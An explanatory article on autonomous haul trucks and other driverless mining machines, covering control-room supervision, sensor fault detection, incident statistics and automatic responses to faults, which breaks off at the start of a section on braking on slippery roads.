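# Sensor faults, alarms and human override in autonomous mines

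## How does an autonomous mine work, and who supervises it?

In an autonomous mine, some of the mobile machines work with no driver aboard, while people in a control room direct and supervise them. Most of these machines are haul trucks, which carry ore and waste rock out of an open pit, but companies also run drills, bulldozers and underground loaders this way. *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023), a study for the US research institute NIOSH that included visits to ten mines, dates the first commercial truck fleets to 2008, in Chile and Australia. Many people still work in the pit, including operators in excavator cabs, drivers of water carts and graders, and technicians who walk up to trucks to repair them.

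Besides steering, a truck driver notices wet roads and strange noises, and talks to other drivers on the radio. In an autonomous mine, sensors, a radio network and a few people at screens have to make up for the driver's absence. Knowing what each of them does on an ordinary trip helps explain what happens when one fails.

### One trip round the circuit

Truck makers build their systems differently. This account follows Hitachi Construction Machinery's design, which its engineers Hamada and Saito described in 2018. *Safety Concept and Architecture for Autonomous Haulage System in Mining* (Ishimoto and Hamada, 2020) sets out the system's safety functions.

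At the start of each trip, a fleet management program assigns the truck a destination based on its location and whether it is full, sending empty trucks to an excavator and loaded ones to a dump. A person in the office can also set the destination by hand.

To set off, the truck needs permission to use the road as well as an assignment. A second program, the traffic control system, divides the route into sections and gives each section to one truck at a time, much as railway signals do with trains. The truck drives through its section without further contact with the centre and requests the next one as it nears the end. If it doesn't receive permission, it stops within its current section. Where two roads merge, one truck holds the junction and the other waits.

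Hamada and Saito chose route permission because radio capacity limits the size of a fleet. A central system that steers traffic by the live position of every vehicle needs constant updates. They estimated that a network able to support 102 vehicles under such a system could support 175 (50 autonomous trucks and 125 crewed vehicles) with route permission.

At the loading area, the excavator operator marks where the truck should stand. The system generates a path to that spot, the truck backs in, and the operator fills the tray. The truck then gets a new destination and receives permission for each section of the route as it travels. It may tip its load into a crusher, over the edge of a waste dump, or in heaps on flat ground, which miners call paddock dumping. It is then available for its next assignment.

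Between these points, the truck follows a stored map of the route and compares it with an estimate of its own position. The estimate comes from satellite positioning and an inertial unit, which measures acceleration and rotation to track movement between satellite fixes. Wheel-speed sensors can also measure how far the truck has rolled. The truck detects obstacles with lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and radar, which does the same with radio waves. Hamada and Saito list no cameras among their truck's main sensors. Cameras matter more on dozers and underground loaders, which a person sometimes has to drive remotely.

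The radio network carries the assignments, the permissions and the vehicle positions. Designers choose how much the trucks depend on it, and Hitachi's system falls between two extremes that Ishimoto and Hamada describe. In one, a central server controls even the trucks' steering and brakes, so a slow network slows the whole mine. In the other, every truck picks its own route, which needs little radio traffic but makes the fleet hard to coordinate.

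### Operating modes and crewed vehicles

A driverless truck may be standing still for several reasons, some much more dangerous than others for a person on foot. In autonomous mode, it may be waiting for permission to move. In exception mode, it has stopped because of a detected condition, such as a vehicle too close to its path, and may drive off by itself when the condition clears. A suspended truck stays where it is until a person releases it. In manual mode, someone in the cab is driving. Indicator lights on the truck show its mode, but people have to look at them and know what they mean. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2019 case in which two trucks in exception mode moved as workers went to board them.

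Crewed vehicles need a different traffic rule because the system has no fixed route for a grader or a light vehicle. Each carries a site awareness system that broadcasts its position and shows the driver where the autonomous trucks are and which sections of road they are permitted to use. The traffic control system also projects a safety bubble around the crewed vehicle. If the bubble overlaps a truck's permitted section, the driver gets a warning and the truck gets an instruction to slow down or stop. A vehicle without this equipment may enter the autonomous area only with an escort that has it.

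This still leaves a lot to the driver, because a heavy truck needs time and distance to stop. Ishimoto and Hamada's design has four layers of protection. The mine provides one layer through its rules and training and another through its barriers and signs. The manufacturer provides the other two, which are the ordinary control functions, such as route permission and obstacle detection, and a separate set of safety functions, such as a remote stop that a person on site can trigger. They designed the manufacturer's layers on the assumption that the mine's layers work, and they state that the machine's functions cannot ensure safety alone.

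Early sites mostly kept crewed haul trucks away from autonomous ones, but Haight and Burgess-Limerick found that more recent installations often run both on the same roads.

### The people

Controllers supervise the trucks from the control room, where they change assignments, answer calls from the pit and deal with trucks that have stopped. One controller quoted by Haight and Burgess-Limerick said the usual staffing was one controller and one "builder" for about 25 trucks.

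The builder maintains the virtual map. A pit changes shape as people dig it, so roads, loading areas and dumps have to change in the software too, and the two versions have to match. They did not in the collision that WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes, where a turning loop existed in the control system but no sign or marking showed it to the driver of a water cart. (Western Australia's code of practice uses "system builder" for something else, the company that supplies or installs the technology.)

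Field crews do the work that needs someone in the pit. They check objects that have stopped a truck, lock areas that trucks must stay out of, and recover trucks that cannot move. They also report road conditions. The trucks cannot detect a wet road, so one person has to notice it and another has to put a speed limit on that part of the map. In *From truck driver to systems engineer*, Pascoe (2023) interviewed 25 workers at a Western Australian mine about the tasks that automation leaves to people. These included building virtual mine models, clearing detected objects, and calling trucks in to load.

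Maintainers now include network, sensor and software specialists as well as mechanics. The supervisor has to make sure that people do the work as planned and that the system keeps running safely. The state's code of practice, *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (Department of Mines and Petroleum, 2015), treats this role as a basic safety function.

None of these people has all the information. The controller can see every truck on the screen but not the road surface, while a grader driver can see the road but knows little of what the rest of the fleet is about to do. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues call this distributed situation awareness. Each person knows part of the situation, and the crew has to keep combining what they know by talking. A fault can therefore be obvious to one person and invisible to the one who has the authority to act on it.

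### Drills, dozers and underground loaders

Other machines divide the work between person and computer differently. A blasthole drill, which makes the holes for explosives, moves slowly and spends most of its time in one place, so collisions are less likely to be severe. One person may run three rigs from a single workstation and can take over the controls for drilling, setting up or moving a rig.

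Dozers are usually semi-autonomous. At the Australian coal mine that Haight and Burgess-Limerick describe, the operator gave each dozer a strip of ground and made the first push by tele-remote operation. The dozer then repeated the push by itself for up to 12 passes before the operator had to reconnect. One person may supervise up to four dozers.

Underground, the operator of a semi-autonomous loader fills the bucket by tele-remote operation, because digging into broken rock has been the hard part to automate. The loader then drives itself to the dump, tips and comes back. Manufacturers have begun to offer automatic bucket filling. Mines keep all people and other equipment out of the zone where the loader works, which is the main difference from a truck. This avoids the problem of shared roads but closes parts of the mine to everyone else.

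### Why control rooms are moving to cities

Most mines first put the truck control room on site. Companies have since moved many controllers to remote operations centres, some hundreds of kilometres away. They did this largely to help with recruitment, because controllers are scarce and a city job is open to people who cannot or will not fly to a remote mine for weeks at a time. Working in a city also cuts out travel around the site. The operator of a Chilean mine pointed out that a driller on site could lose half an hour each way getting to lunch.

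Controllers who move to a remote operations centre lose casual contact with the people in the pit, and those who have never worked in the field may find it harder to interpret what those people report. Haight and Burgess-Limerick visited one underground mine that kept its loader control room below ground to help communication. Western Australia's 2015 code of practice does not cover remote operations centres.

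### How many machines there are

The number of autonomous trucks has grown fast. Mining Technology, a trade publication, reported 2,080 worldwide in July 2024 and 3,832 a year later, and expected close to 5,000 by the end of 2030. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) put the total at 5,684 in July 2026, already above that forecast. The count includes "autonomous-ready" trucks, which have the equipment but may still run with drivers, so the number running driverless is lower by an unknown amount.

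China accounts for nearly all of the recent growth. It had 562 of these trucks in July 2024 and 3,843 in July 2026, about two thirds of the world total. Australia, long the leader, went from 927 to 1,024 between July 2024 and July 2025. The Chinese manufacturers Tonly and LGMG now rank ahead of Komatsu and Caterpillar.

There are far fewer autonomous drills. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Surface Blasthole Drills in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) found 426 at surface mines in June 2026, 166 of them in Australia. This count, too, includes drills that have the technology installed but may not be running autonomously.

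### The safety record

In *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection*, Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022) analysed 998 haul truck incidents at BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine in Western Australia from the financial years 2014 to 2018, when the mine switched from trucks with drivers to driverless ones. The site's incident rate fell by 91%, from 589 per million truck hours in the first year to 51 in the last.

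I would be a mistake to lean on the exact size of that drop.

Pooled over the whole period, the same study gives 968 incidents per million hours for crewed trucks and 866 for driverless ones, a gap of only about a tenth. These pooled rates are inconsistent with the annual ones. The highest annual rate for the site was 858, and a pooled average cannot exceed the highest annual rate, so some of the hours or counts must be wrong. The direction of the change is probably right, but its size is uncertain.

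The counts by type are more informative. Of the 566 incidents with crewed trucks, 136 involved an injury to the driver. The 432 incidents with driverless trucks included three injuries, all to technicians. That gap is much too wide for an error in the hours to explain. It exists because the driverless trucks had nobody in the cab. But they left their lanes 190 times, and 135 incidents were detections of a possible collision with another machine. Pascoe and colleagues also found that staff had filed many driverless incidents under "financial" rather than "safety" impact, so a search for safety incidents alone would have missed them.

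Rio Tinto also reported fewer collision near misses at its autonomous sites, with about 0.27 per million truck hours compared with 2.76 at its crewed sites. However, most of the autonomous sites are in Australia, and Haight and Burgess-Limerick caution that they may differ from the crewed sites in ways other than automation.

The main public source on what goes wrong in autonomous mines is a set of short incident summaries from the Western Australian regulator. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues, at the University of Queensland, reviewed the 53 that involved autonomous haul trucks between January 2010 and May 2021. The largest group, 18, were encroachments, in which a crewed vehicle entered the path assigned to an autonomous truck. Seven of those ended in a collision. In another ten incidents, trucks lost traction on wet roads, and two of those led to one autonomous truck hitting another. Haight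 and Burgess-Limerick, working from the same summaries, also counted ten failures of mechanical or electrical parts and three incidents in which a person was driving the truck.

These counts cannot give a rate, because the summaries do not record how many hours the trucks ran. If the trucks had worked 2 million hours in those years, for example, 18 encroachments would be 9 per million hours, but with 20 million hours the rate would be 0.9. About four in ten of these encroachments ended in a collision, but the share among all encroachments is probably lower, because mines report the serious cases and few of the harmless ones. Jimblebar's own log held 432 driverless incidents from a few years at one mine, eight times as many as the regulator's summaries for the whole state over more than a decade.

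The records also cover a narrow geographic range. Haight and Burgess-Limerick sought detailed incident descriptions internationally but could get them only from Australia. A search of 91,957 US injury and near-miss records from 2010 to 2020 found none involving automated mining equipment. Most of the Chinese fleet started work after these studies ended, and the studies include no incidents from it.

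## How can a machine tell that one of its sensors is wrong?

Sensor integrity is how far people can trust a sensor's output, including whether the system detects errors in it. The computer on a driverless truck has only sensor data to rely on, whereas a driver who doubts the speedometer can look out of the window. The computer therefore has to compare each reading with what is physically possible, with another sensor's reading, or with a prediction based on the truck's recent movement. These checks catch some faults within a second but miss others.

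### Types of fault

ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can make a component fail. A fault may produce an error, a difference between the measured value and the correct one. The error may lead to a failure, in which the component stops doing its job. If a stone cracks a lidar's window, the crack is the fault, the incorrect distance reading it causes is the error, and the missed obstacle is the failure. Automatic checks mostly detect errors, and a technician often has to find the fault behind them.

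*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts the faults of cameras, lidar and radar by cause: hardware, environment, calibration, software, and combinations of these. Sorting faults by what the output looks like is more useful for designing a check, because the computer has only the output to work with. Most of the causes in this table come from that review.

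| Fault | What the output looks like | A possible cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dead | No data | The sensor's software crashes |
| Frozen | The same reading over and over | The electronics resend the last good scan |
| Biased | Wrong by a constant amount | A calibration error adds to every distance |
| Drifting | Wrong by a slowly growing amount | Heat or ageing shifts the calibration |
| Intermittent | Good data with gaps | Vibration loosens a connector |
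| Blocked | Weak or missing returns from one direction | Mud covers part of the window |
| Misaligned | Correct distances in the wrong direction | A knock or a repair turns the sensor |
| Delayed | Correct data about the past | Processing is slow or the timestamp is wrong |
| Jammed | Noise or false objects | Another radar or lidar interferes |

Delay is easy to underestimate because every value was correct when the sensor measured it. A truck travelling at 40 km/h covers about 9 m in 0.8 seconds, so a scan that arrives 0.8 seconds late makes a stationary obstacle ahead appear about 9 m further away than it is.

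### A working sensor can still miss the hazard

A sensor can work correctly and still miss a hazard that is outside what it can measure. For road vehicles, a separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise from the limits of a system rather than from a malfunction. It applies to a working lidar in thick dust, while a lidar with a failing laser falls under ISO 26262. The wet-road slides in the Western Australian records also came from a limit of the system.

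What people should do next depends on whether the sensor is faulty or conditions are preventing it from measuring. A working lidar that cannot measure through dust will keep passing its self-test, and replacing it will not help.

Incident reports often leave out the information needed to tell a broken sensor from a blind spot. In October 2018, an autonomous drill in Western Australia hit a parked light vehicle while moving to a new drilling area. The mine stopped the rest of its autonomous fleet and tested the hazard detection systems. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues point out that the published summary does not explain why obstacle avoidance failed. The mine would need to repair a broken sensor, but a blind spot would require a new design or a rule against parking there.

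Working sensors also miss parts of objects in plain view. *Non-Line-of-Sight Perception Method for Autonomous Haul Trucks in Open-Pit Mines*, from July 2026, reports a test at a mine's unloading area with two trucks, one partly behind the other. From 70 m, lidar recovered 53.8% of the volume of the front truck, which was visible, and radar recovered 23.8%. Combining them gave 72.7%. These figures don't measure how often the system would have missed the truck, because detecting half of it may be enough to trigger the brakes.

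### Simple checks

A sensor can first test itself by checking its own voltages, temperature, memory and laser power at start-up and at intervals afterwards. These self-tests find failed electronics but not a sensor that someone has bumped out of alignment.

A heartbeat is a short message that a device sends at fixed intervals. If none arrives in time, the receiver treats the device, or the radio link to it, as dead. It is hard to choose how long the receiver should wait. *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over* (Mukherjee, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) allowed 1.5 seconds on a tunnel robot whose lidar delivered about five scans a second. A haul truck at 40 km/h would travel 17 m in that time, which is a reason to set a shorter limit. But with a short limit, ordinary brief radio interruptions can also trigger the alarm. The Department of Mines and Petroleum tells mine planners to consider delay,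 lost data packets, and the time a vehicle takes to switch from one wireless cell to the next, any of which can hold up a heartbeat.

A heartbeat shows only that messages are arriving. A frozen lidar that resends its last good scan will pass this check unless the receiver also checks the timestamps or looks for identical scans while the truck is moving.

Range checks reject values that cannot be right, such as a wheel speed of 300 km/h. Rate checks reject changes that are too fast. Suppose a truck never exceeds 60 km/h and gets ten position fixes a second. It can move at most 1.7 m between fixes, so a jump of 5 m must be an error. A constant bias of half a metre passes both checks, because each value and each change is plausible.

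Cross-checks compare sensors that work on different physical principles. A truck can compare its wheel speed with its speed from satellite positioning, or a lidar's distance to a wall with a radar's. A disagreement shows that something is wrong, but not what. If a truck's wheels lock on a wet ramp, wheel speed and satellite speed will disagree even though both sensors are working.

If two sensors disagree, the system cannot tell from the disagreement alone which one to discard. A third sensor allows two-out-of-three voting, in which the system accepts a value if at least two sensors agree within a set tolerance, and flags any sensor that disagrees with them. For example, if three sensors give 20.1 m, 20.3 m and 23.0 m, the system uses the first two and reports a suspected fault in the third.

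The benefit of having three sensors can be large. Suppose each one independently has a 1% chance of being wrong at any moment. The chance that at least two are wrong together is then 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 1 in 3,400.

### The residual test

Range checks use fixed limits. A residual test is sharper because it uses a limit that depends on what the truck was just doing.

The usual tool is a Kalman filter, a program that keeps a running estimate of the truck's position and of how uncertain that estimate is. At each step, it predicts the next reading from the last estimate and the truck's motion, then subtracts the prediction from the actual reading. Engineers call the difference the innovation, or residual, and write it as ν. If everything is working, ν should have a variance S, which combines the uncertainty of the prediction with the known noise of the sensor.

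In one dimension, the normalised innovation test calculates ν²/S. If the errors follow a normal distribution and S is correct, this value exceeds 6.63 only 1% of the time for a working sensor, so the test treats anything larger as a possible fault.

Suppose the filter predicts that a truck is 50.0 m from a junction, and a new satellite fix puts it at 51.2 m, a disagreement of 1.2 m. S is 0.16 m², so the standard deviation is 0.4 m.

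ν²/S = 1.2² / 0.16 = 1.44 / 0.16 = 9.0

Since 9.0 is above 6.63, the system rejects the fix. If the prediction had been less certain and S had been 0.36 m², the same disagreement would have given 4.0 and the fix would have passed. An engineer who sets S too high to keep the trucks moving also lets larger errors pass the test, perhaps without meaning to.

### The cost of false triggers

The truck runs the test on every reading. At ten readings a second, a 1% false trigger rate means that a working sensor trips the threshold about once every 10 seconds.

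A common remedy is to act only after several trips in a row. If errors are independent, the probability of three in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million. At ten readings a second, each truck would have a false trigger about once in 28 hours. Across 25 trucks, about as many as one controller supervises, that is still about one an hour from a single test on a single sensor. If these false triggers reach the controller, they also make the controller slower to respond to real ones.

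It is optimistic to assume that false trips are independent, because a satellite signal that bounces off a pit wall will probably still be bouncing a tenth of a second later. If the reading after a false trip had a 30% chance of tripping too, three in a row would happen every two or three minutes on each truck, rather than once a day.

Waiting for three trips also delays the response to real faults. In the example above, a steady error of 1.2 m would trip the test on only about two thirds of readings, because random noise sometimes makes the disagreement smaller. Three trips in a row would take about 0.7 seconds on average, and a truck at 40 km/h would travel 8 m in that time. Raising the threshold to 15.1 reduces false trips to one reading in 10,000, but increases the smallest disagreement that trips the test from about 1.0 m to nearly 1.6 m.

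### Why slow drift and shared causes escape

The residual test works best on sudden errors. After each reading that passes, the filter moves its estimate part of the way towards that reading. If the sensor drifts slowly, the estimate drifts with it and the residual stays small.

Suppose a position sensor takes ten readings a second and drifts by 1 cm a second, and the filter moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each reading. The residual from the drift settles at 1 cm, which gives a test statistic, ν²/S, of about 0.0006, far too small to trip the test. After five minutes, the estimated position is 3 m wrong, three times the size of a sudden error that would trip it. To catch the drift, the machine has to compare the sensor with something that doesn't drift in the same way, such as a surveyed marker, or use a test that adds up small residuals over a long period.

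Voting among sensors gives little protection against faults that share a cause. In the invented case of three sensors that are each wrong 1% of the time, suppose that one fault in ten affects all three at once. The chance of a wrong majority rises from about 1 in 3,400 to about 1 in 800. Most of that risk comes from the shared fault, so adding a fourth or fifth sensor of the same kind would barely help.

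Many things in a mine can make several sensors go wrong together. One splash of mud can cover several sensors, and one power supply or clock may serve them all. A technician can load the same wrong calibration file into each one. Position estimates are also vulnerable. *Vehicle Autonomy to Ecosystem Intelligence* (Anti, Frimpong and Raza, 2026), a review of 100 studies on surface mines, notes that deep pits weaken satellite positioning and rough roads degrade the inertial units that back it up.

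Possenti and colleagues single out calibration and software faults as hard for a system that blends data from several sensors. If a lidar is misaligned, each sensor still appears healthy by itself, and giving more weight to the "better" one does not remove the offset. Late or frozen data is already corrupted before the system blends it. They recommend detecting calibration faults by monitoring whether the sensors agree, and software faults by checking timestamps and frame order.

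### What dust and mud do to lidar, radar and cameras

Airborne dust weakens a lidar's signal on the way out and again on the way back. A standard formula for the surviving fraction is exp(−2σr), where r is the distance to the object and σ measures how strongly the air weakens light per metre. Visibility is roughly 3.912/σ. If dust cuts visibility to 50 m, an object 30 m away returns about 0.9% of the light it would return through perfectly clear air, compared with 79% when visibility is 1 km. These values are illustrative, and a real lidar's range also depends on its laser, its detector and the target.

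Dust reflects light, so a lidar can report an object where there is only a cloud of dust. Anti and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which these reflections began to affect distance readings once the dust let through less than about 71% to 74% of the light. They also report that dust cuts lidar range by more than half in extreme cases.

Software can remove some of these false objects. In field tests at construction sites, *Autoware in Construction* (2026) found that dust returned much weaker echoes than the traffic cones and mannequin behind it, so a filter could delete the weakest points above ground level. However, the ground behind the dust also returned weak echoes. A dull, dirty object there might do the same, and the filter would then delete a real obstacle. *Dust Filtering in LIDAR Point Clouds Using Deep Learning for Mining Applications* (October 2025) describes a filter that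 learns to recognise dust from examples. Its developers were applying it to underground loaders and rock-breaking hammers but did not yet have field data from either.

Dirt on a lidar's window may matter more than dust in the air, at least at short range. *AVD* (2026), a project on a remotely operated wheelchair, compared 2,025 lidar scans of objects between about 0.1 and 1 m away. The average result was 95.9% of the clear-air level in mist and 92.6% in dust, but 76.6% with a thin film over the lidar's opening. No scan lost the whole forward view, so a heartbeat check would have found nothing wrong. The small losses in mist and dust probably don't apply to haul trucks, which have to detect obstacles tens of metres away through far more dust.

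Radar works much better in dry dust because its wavelength is far longer than the particles are wide. Anti and colleagues describe long trials with lidar and radar mounted side by side on working haul trucks, in which the radar's range and number of detections stayed stable through dusty shifts.

Kang, Hamidi and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Dust and Moisture Surface Contaminants on Automotive Radar Sensor Frequencies*, spread test dust, water and mud on a plastic plate and measured how much radar signal passed through. Dry dust caused losses of up to 3 decibels (dB) and wet mud up to 20 dB, where each 10 dB is a tenfold loss of power. In use, the signal crosses the dirt twice, and the echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so a one-way loss of 6 dB halves the radar's range and a loss of 20 dB would cut it to a tenth.

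The loss of range is less certain than those figures suggest. Kang and colleagues conclude that a 3 dB loss reduces range by 10%, but their rule gives 29%. They also tested a complete radar against a simulated target. One mud sample weakened the signal by 16 dB in one direction but reduced the echo by only 16.5 dB. The echo crosses the mud twice, so it should have lost about 32 dB.

In their drying test, the loss from that sample fell from 16.1 dB to 6.7 dB after five minutes in an oven at 42 °C, and to 1.0 dB after ten. A muddy radar on a hot day could therefore recover before a technician reaches the truck, leaving a fault report and a sensor that passes every test. Mines also water their roads to keep dust down, which helps the lidar but creates mud that can coat the radar.

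Even a clean radar can provide only a coarse check on lidar. *Resilient Decentralized Radar-LiDAR-Inertial Odometry in Challenging Subterranean Environments* (2026) found that in a smoke-free tunnel, lidar showed the tunnel's shape clearly, while the points from several radars were sparse and formed no recognisable structure. Reflections from walls and floors also produce false radar points.

Dust, glare, darkness and vibration impair cameras. Anti and colleagues cite an object detector modified and trained for dark mine scenes. Its mean average precision, a score that reflects both missed objects and false detections, was 71.9%, only 4.4 percentage points higher than the unmodified version's.

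### Detecting the loss before the data stops

Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether a machine can recognise a failing lidar while it is still sending data. They drove a ground robot along two tunnel routes, once in clear air and once in dense artificial smoke. The software calculated 12 measures for each lidar scan, including the number of returns, how densely they clustered, their brightness, and the gap between the lidar-based and radar-based positions.

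A neural network learned to reproduce the normal pattern of these measures from clear-air data alone. In smoke, the pattern changed and the network reproduced it badly. When the average error rose above the 99th percentile of the clear-air errors, the robot switched from lidar to radar for its position. Under a separate rule, the robot also switched if the newest scan was more than 1.5 seconds old, because the network cannot detect a fault without new scans.

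On one smoky route, the robot switched away from lidar after 78 seconds, which was 52 seconds before the lidar data went stale. The lidar-based position later diverged by an average of about 18 km.

Mukherjee and colleagues then removed groups of measures to find out which ones gave the early warning. Without the measures of the number and spacing of lidar points, the switch came only 5 seconds before the data went stale. Removing the comparison between lidar and radar positions changed the timing by only about a quarter of a second, so the early warning in this run came from the lidar point measures.

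I think this method is promising, but I wouldn't yet treat the results as evidence for haul trucks. The test consisted of four runs, used smoke instead of mine dust, and had no independent record of the robot's position. Nobody can say whether 78 seconds was the right moment to switch or too early. The network also evaluates 100 scans at a time, which is about 20 seconds of data at five scans a second. That suits smoke that thickens gradually, but a truck can drive into a dust cloud in a second or two.

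### Testing a detector with injected faults

Real sensor faults are rare, and there is seldom a record of when they began. Testers therefore add known faults to good data, a method called fault injection. They take a recording from working sensors, choose a fault and the frames it affects, alter those frames, and run the detector on the result. Because they know which frames are bad, they can easily measure how many faults the detector found, how long it took to find them, and how often it reported a fault in clean data.

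Possenti and colleagues released a free toolkit for testing fault detectors in November 2026. It has 94 fault routines: 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. Most have four levels of severity. Some faults can grow from mild to extreme during a test, so testers can check whether a detector misses slow drift. The toolkit can also simulate delays of up to eight frames and a camera that keeps repeating its last good image.

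A detector that does well on these tests may still do badly in a mine. Possenti and colleagues have not calibrated the severity levels against damaged sensors, so "severe" mud in the software may be lighter or heavier than severe mud on a real sensor. Their examples use road-driving data, and they have not yet used the toolkit to score a detector. The toolkit also processes cameras, lidar and radar separately, so testers must coordinate the faults themselves to simulate mud covering all three at once, which is the case that voting handles worst.

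### Diagnostic coverage and performance levels

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control systems working correctly. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and ISO 13849 applies to machinery controls. Both require designers to estimate how often a safety function could fail dangerously and how many of those failures the built-in checks would detect.

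Diagnostic coverage is the detected share of dangerous failures:

DC = λ_DD / (λ_DD + λ_DU)

Here λ_DD is the rate of dangerous failures that the checks detect, and λ_DU is the rate of those they miss. ISO 13849 calls coverage of 60% to 90% low, 90% to 99% medium, and 99% or more high. Anything below 60% counts as none.

As an invented example, suppose a lidar fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, and a fleet of 25 trucks works 150,000 hours a year. If diagnostics detect 90% of these failures, the fleet would have an undetected one about once in seven years, compared with once in 67 years if they detect 99%, so the last few percentage points are worth paying for.

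ISO 13849 grades a complete safety function, such as "detect an obstacle and stop", from performance level a to level e. Level a allows between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per hour, and level e allows between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. The grade depends on how reliable the parts are, whether a second channel remains if one fails, the diagnostic coverage, and the precautions against failures with a shared cause. IEC 61508 instead uses safety integrity levels from 1 to 4, and its level 2 corresponds roughly to performance level d, which allows between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. In the invented example, a single lidar with 90% diagnostic coverage would use up the whole allowance for level d, leaving none for the computer or the brakes.

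Western Australia's 2015 code of practice lists both standards as examples that may apply, but the Department of Mines and Petroleum leaves the required level to a risk assessment for each system. The code calls for designs that shut down to a safe condition when part of the system fails. It also calls for mines to calibrate and test machines after repairs and upgrades, and when a machine returns to autonomous service, which is the most likely time to catch a sensor that a repair has misaligned.

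Diagnostic coverage counts only equipment failures, so these grades don't account for dust in front of a working lidar. A truck could have 99% coverage and still have no way to tell that it cannot detect the road ahead.

### The 2018 recovery collision

A system can lack essential information even when nothing has broken, as in a collision in October 2018. An autonomous truck had stopped on a ramp in a Western Australian open pit, and the mine set up a single lane so that other autonomous trucks could pass it. A worker who came to recover the truck drove it manually up the ramp and into the path of a second truck that was passing, and the two collided.

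Burgess-Limerick and colleagues explain that after a restart, the recovered truck's site awareness system did not immediately broadcast its position. The worker drove off before the broadcast began. Nothing in the cab showed that it had not started, and the worker could not see a second truck coming from behind. By the time the recovered truck was in its path, the second truck could not stop.

Every component worked as designed, so a self-test would have found no fault. A heartbeat check could have detected the missing broadcast, but only if the system was programmed to require a broadcast from a truck that had just restarted. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues argue that risk assessments that cover only failed parts will miss cases like this, and they recommend methods that also examine the information people and machines get from each other. Here, a cab light confirming the broadcast, or an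 interlock that held the brakes on until it began, would probably have been enough.

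## What should the machine do by itself when a fault appears?

When a check finds a fault, the truck usually has to respond before anyone in the control room can. If a controller took 10 seconds to notice a message, work out what it meant and press a button, a truck moving at 40 km/h would travel 111 m. The New South Wales Resources Regulator's guideline *Autonomous mobile mining plant* warns that people are slower to identify a developing problem when nobody is on board to hear or feel it.

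ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2017), the international standard for these machines, requires every autonomous machine to have an on-board means of stopping, in addition to a button with which the operator can stop the whole fleet. ISO replaced that edition in 2019 and confirmed the newer one in 2024.

The automatic response should bring the machine to a safe state, which does not always mean stopping it. The Department of Mines and Petroleum defines a safe state as one in which a hazardous event is unlikely, whether the machine is operating or shut down. For example, a truck may be safe creeping along a dry, empty road on its backup sensors but unsafe stopped across a junction. The department also suggests restricted modes after some non-critical events. In this degraded operation, the truck keeps working under tighter limits, such as a lower top speed.

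### How far a truck travels before it stops

Stopping distance has two parts: the distance the truck covers before the brakes take hold, and the distance it covers while braking.

distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

Here v is the speed, t the delay and a the deceleration. An example truck travels at 40 km/h (11.1 m/s), has a delay of one second, and can slow at 2 m/s² on a dry road and 1 m/s² on a wet one.

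Dry: 11.1 + 123.5 / 4 = 42 m

Wet: 11.1 + 123.5 / 2 = 73 m

To stop within 42 m on the wet road, the truck would have to be travelling at about 30 km/h when the fault appeared.

These distances determine how much time a person has to respond. If the truck detects an obstacle 80 m ahead on the dry road, it can wait 3.4 seconds before braking. On the wet road it can wait only 0.6 seconds, which is not enough time for anyone to read an alarm.

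Slope affects stopping distance as much as water does. A 10% downhill grade reduces deceleration by almost 1 m/s², so the dry-road truck would need just over 70 m to stop, and the wet-road truck would barely slow down.

Real roads often have more grip than this. *Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines*, a code of practice that the state's Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety published in 2026, uses a friction factor of 0.47 for a good, dry road if a mine has no test results of its own. That is equivalent to a deceleration of 4.6 m/s², which would stop the truck on the flat in about 25 m. But RSHQ, the Queensland regulator, warns that watering can reduce a clay surface's friction by up to half. Halving the code's figure would increase the stopping distance on a 10% downhill ramp from 28 m to 58 m.

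### Six possible responses

Every automatic response relies on something still being true after the fault.

| Response | The road | The surroundings | The remaining sensors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continue on redundant sensors | Grip is normal | No hazard lies outside the area they cover | They can do the whole job and don't share the fault |
| Slow down | There is grip for gentle braking | Traffic behind can slow too | They detect hazards, perhaps at shorter range |
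| Finish the manoeuvre and park | The way to the parking place is passable | It stays clear until the truck arrives | Positioning and obstacle detection work until then |
| Brake normally | There is grip for braking and steering together | Nothing is within the normal stopping distance | Positioning works until the truck is at rest |
| Brake hard | There is grip for full braking | Traffic behind can stop in time | None needed, if the truck can brake in a straight line |
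| Stop the whole zone | Every truck has grip, wherever it is | No truck comes to rest somewhere dangerous | The stop command reaches every truck |

The truck can reasonably continue if it has a true backup for the failed sensor. According to BSI, the British standards body, the 2019 edition of the ISO standard ensures that a machine can keep a safe state when one of its positioning mechanisms fails or deteriorates. However, a truck running on its backup has no spare for the next fault, so it makes sense to limit how long it continues, for example to the rest of the current trip.

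Slowing down suits a sensor that has lost range but still works. The truck can slow to a speed at which it could stop within the sensor's remaining range. If dust cut that range to 25 m, the example truck could drive at about 30 km/h on the dry road and 22 km/h on the wet one. This fails if the truck doesn't measure the remaining range correctly or doesn't detect that the road is wet.

A machine should finish its manoeuvre when the fault can wait a minute and stopping where it is would create a new hazard. For example, a truck halfway across a junction should probably clear the junction before stopping.

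Stopping the whole zone is the broadest response, and it makes most sense when nobody knows where a person is. In February 2024, a worker in a light vehicle entered an autonomous-only area at a Canadian mine, and the mine halted all autonomous hauling, according to the Government of British Columbia's *Weekly Summary of Reported Incidents* (2024). But a zone stop also brakes any trucks on wet ramps, most of which are nowhere near the person.

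### When braking makes a slide worse

The obvious rule for a machine with nobody on board is to stop when in doubt. This rule relies on the brakes stopping the truck at the point the computer has calculated.

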